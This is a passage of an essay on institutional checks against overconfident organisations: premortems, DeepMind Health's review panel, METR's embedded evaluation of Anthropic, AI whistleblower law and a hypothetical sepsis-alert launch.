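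These were short laboratory discussions, and the researchers counted thoughts and solutions rather than checking whether a company avoided a bad launch. A devil's advocate may also be better than no opposition. In Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, people who heard one made better decisions than people who heard only an expert's recommendation. But if a company already employs someone who disagrees, it should invite that person to the meeting. An anonymous poll beforehand could show whether such a person exists.

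Another method is to imagine that the project has already failed and ask everyone why it failed. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised this as the "premortem", citing a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or uncertain. People gave more reasons when the event was certain, and whether it was past or future made little difference.

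Mitchell and colleagues measured the explanations people produced, not whether they were correct. Their experiment therefore does not support the claim, common in popular accounts, that a premortem makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the causes of an outcome. A later study by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) is closer to real use. In it, 178 people evaluated a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, which is a reasonable assumption about people who believe in a mission.

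A premortem lets employees criticise a project without seeming disloyal, because their manager has asked them to list reasons for failure. The experiments did not measure this advantage. A convinced team can still waste the exercise by imagining only failures that reflect well on it. At a company that believes it is saving lives, employees will think of "we launched too late" more easily than "we harmed patients".

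### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

When DeepMind launched its health unit in February 2016, it also announced a panel of nine Independent Reviewers. They included the editor of The Lancet, a venture capitalist and Julian Huppert, a former MP whom the others elected as chair. DeepMind (2017) said it had invited them "long before any regulatory or media criticism". New Scientist published its report about two months after the announcement, so the order is right, though "long" somewhat overstates the gap.

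The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described its terms in its first annual report. Mustafa Suleyman had appointed the members personally, though none had worked with him before. They were unpaid, signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press whenever they wished. They had £50,000 a year to hire experts of their choice, and when they spent £59,315, DeepMind covered the difference. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. The terms gave them no power to stop or delay a project.

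Few companies have given critics as much freedom as the panel had. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society, quoted by the Science Media Centre, praised its access and separate budget and said other companies should do the same.

The first report came out in July 2017, in the same week as the Information Commissioner's ruling. The reviewers had hired security analysts, who found ten minor weaknesses and one of medium severity in DeepMind's systems, and had asked medical specialists to assess each project. The reviewers praised DeepMind's security and its work with patients, but said that its original agreement with the Royal Free lacked clarity, that it had not fully understood how complex the problems were, and that it had done too little to address public fears about Google.

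The reviewers asked the law firm Mills & Reeve for an opinion on the transfer of records, and the firm concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor. The reviewers then treated any breach as a matter for the hospital and declined to comment further. The ICO reached the same view of DeepMind's legal role. But the reviewers had also written that a company so close to Google should meet a higher standard than others. By that standard, they could have asked whether DeepMind should have accepted 1.6 million records at all.

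medConfidential compared the report to a child's alibi: "It wasn't me! Ask my mum". That was unkind to the reviewers, who had expected the regulators to finish first and did not want to prejudice the investigation. A more worrying criticism came from Quartz, which reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data, despite their special access.

DeepMind Health accepted nearly all the reviewers' recommendations. In its reply, *Independent Reviewers* (2017), it promised to publish all its NHS contracts, hold events for patients and pay each reviewer £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS. It played down only the concern that hospitals might use data from Streams to judge their staff, saying that existing systems already recorded when people did things. The reviewers had made the same point, so the company was not simply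 dismissing their concern.

Accepting this advice was a fairly easy test, however. Publishing contracts and meeting patients took effort, but a company could do both without doubting that Streams was good. None of the recommendations involved giving up data or postponing a launch.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel demanded more of the company in its second report, in June 2018. The panel set out 12 principles against which it would judge DeepMind every year, and urged the company to explain how it planned to make money. It also pointed out that DeepMind had promised never to connect patient data to Google services, yet planned to use Google's cloud for a breast-screening project. The reviewers did not think this put data at risk, but they wanted DeepMind to say exactly what the promise meant.

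They also asked what would happen to DeepMind's voluntary commitments if Alphabet, its parent company, gave it new instructions or a new chief executive took over: "could this all be ended?" They recommended finding ways to make promises last even where the law did not enforce them.

The panel was meanwhile becoming slightly less independent. The reviewers accepted new terms that gave DeepMind's head of applied AI, Suleyman, the final say on new members. DeepMind also asked for at least five working days' notice of anything they published outside the annual report. Such notice is a normal courtesy and gives a company time to correct errors. The power to reject new members is a bigger problem, because a company could use it over several years to fill a panel with agreeable people.

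In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) promised more clarity about the "binding legal frameworks" that governed the company's NHS partnerships. But the reviewers had asked about promises that were not legally binding, and he did not say how those promises would survive a change of leader or owner.

The move to Google came five months later. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) presented it as a way to help millions of patients, but Research Professional News reported that it also ended the panel. In a news report reposted by the trade association BIIA, the company explained that the panel had been a governance structure for a UK entity, and the unit was now joining a global one. That is a reason to redesign the panel, but not obviously to abolish it. Medical Device Network later reported that Google had announced no plans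 to replace the panel or to publish its NHS contracts.

According to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, Google had discussed restructuring the panel before disbanding it. Members had reportedly questioned their access to information and how much their recommendations counted. The reviewers were free to criticise DeepMind, but DeepMind's owner could end the panel at any time.

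### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. He named the nonprofit METR as an example. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. He also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

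Under an arrangement that began on 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

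The first results followed on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

METR was also able to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the public report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's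 public sentence was defensible, but it sounded more reassuring than the private estimate. DeepMind's reviewers, with their quarterly meetings and hired experts, would have struggled to catch such a small difference.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason if a faster race is dangerous, but a company that only wanted to keep its lead would give the same reason.

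| | DeepMind Health's reviewers | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | Suleyman | Anthropic |
| Access | Broad, partly through experts they hired | Internal tools and desks for six people |
| Publication | Free at first; later five days' notice for separate reports | Own conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Power to stop a project | None | None announced |
| Who can end the arrangement | DeepMind or its owner | Anthropic, according to Gyges |

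Dismissing METR would probably embarrass Anthropic more than closing the panel embarrassed Google. Anthropic made its promise in public and has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. But the pledge does not specify which evaluators, so a company could replace a difficult one with an easier one without breaking the pledge.

A more basic problem, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, as there are for auditing a company's accounts. Evaluators therefore rely largely on judgement, and she thinks others need to see the evidence to improve on their verdicts. If she is right, redactions do more damage in AI evaluations than in financial audits.

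Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. It warns that this may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo is an evaluator, so it has a stake in the proposal, but the warning is sound. No one has yet reported a case in which embedded evaluators changed a decision at Anthropic.

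Competitors have copied part of the arrangement. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

### Legal protection for staff

Staff see a company every day, unlike outside evaluators, who see it for only a few months. After the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, California passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not be illegal, which addresses one complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority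 or a manager with power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and inform directors every quarter.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover contractors or, for example, a recruiter who sees an alarming email, though other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct. The law defines "catastrophic" harm, roughly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so most harmful products don't meet the definition. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who goes straight to a journalist.

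The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, in areas that include product safety and data protection. Organisations must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Someone who reports to an authority and gets no proper response can go public without losing protection. If an employer punishes a whistleblower, it has to prove that it had another reason.

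In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened a channel through which people can anonymously report breaches of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions, in any EU language. The European Commission said that from 2 August 2026 the EU Whistleblower Directive would explicitly protect people who make such reports. It is uncertain how much that protection would help an engineer employed in San Francisco, where many of the relevant people work.

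OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. Publishing a policy lets outsiders compare it with the law and lets employees read it without asking the people they may want to report. How well a policy works still depends on who investigates. If complaints about a launch go to an executive who has promised that launch to investors, anonymity will do little to get those complaints a fair hearing.

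There seem to be no public figures yet on how many people have used California's protections or the AI Office's channel. The attorney general's first annual summary is due from January 2027. A low number could mean either that staff had few concerns or that they did not trust the channel.

Older evidence from corporate fraud suggests that protection alone is not enough. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Of the employees who had revealed fraud under their own names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed. Employees exposed 41% of the health care cases but only 14% of the others. The paper attributed the difference to a law that lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of the money it recovers. SB 53 has no such reward. But rewards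 could attract weak complaints, and a sincere believer might care less about money than about getting the problem fixed.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect people across the AI industry who report security flaws, legal violations or dangers to the public. It does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

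### One objection to a launch

A data analyst at the sepsis company finds that its alert misses 30% of cases in patients aged 80 or over, compared with 10% in everyone else. The company plans to launch the alert in six weeks. She writes a memo to her manager asking for a delay.

The project team completed the impact assessment in the spring, when it had only the average figures, and rated the risk to patients as low. Nobody has to reopen the assessment unless the product changes, which it has not. Her objection would require a reassessment only if new evidence also counted as a reason for one.

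The company also has a written condition that it will not launch the alert if it misses more than 15% of cases. The alert misses 30% of cases in patients of 80 or over, who account for 15% of all cases, and 10% of cases in younger patients. Its overall miss rate is therefore 0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 10% = 13%, which meets the condition. Whoever wrote the condition meant it to protect patients, but it limits only the average miss rate, so it allows the higher rate among the oldest patients.

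At the launch meeting, a colleague plays devil's advocate and asks whether hospitals will pay for the alert. The analyst is not there, because the meeting is for team leaders. She does contribute to the company's premortem, where she writes "misses sepsis in the very old" on a card. The facilitator files it under "accuracy" with six others, and the summary records that the team discussed accuracy and feels comfortable. If the facilitator had given each card to a named person to investigate, someone would have had to look at her figures.

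The company has a panel of outside reviewers, modelled on DeepMind's. They have full access, but they are studying data security this year and do not know that the memo exists. If she writes to them directly, they can publish a warning after five working days. They cannot delay the launch, and next year's panel will need the company's approval.

She could also report the problem formally. SB 53 does not apply, because the company is not a frontier AI developer. If she works in an EU country, the Directive probably covers her report, since a faulty medical product is a product safety issue. The company would have to acknowledge the report within a week but would have three months to respond, so its response could come after the launch, which is in six weeks.

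Everyone involved may be sincere, and the launch may even be right, because an alert that misses 30% of cases in older patients could still be better than no alert. But the company would be launching it without anyone having considered whether that is true.

Suppose each of the five safeguards (the assessment, the written condition, the discussion, the reviewers and the reporting channel) has a 40% chance of making the company examine her figures before the launch. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. If all five depend on her manager passing on the memo, and there is an even chance that he does not, it falls to 46%. If one of the five does not depend on him, it rises to 66%.
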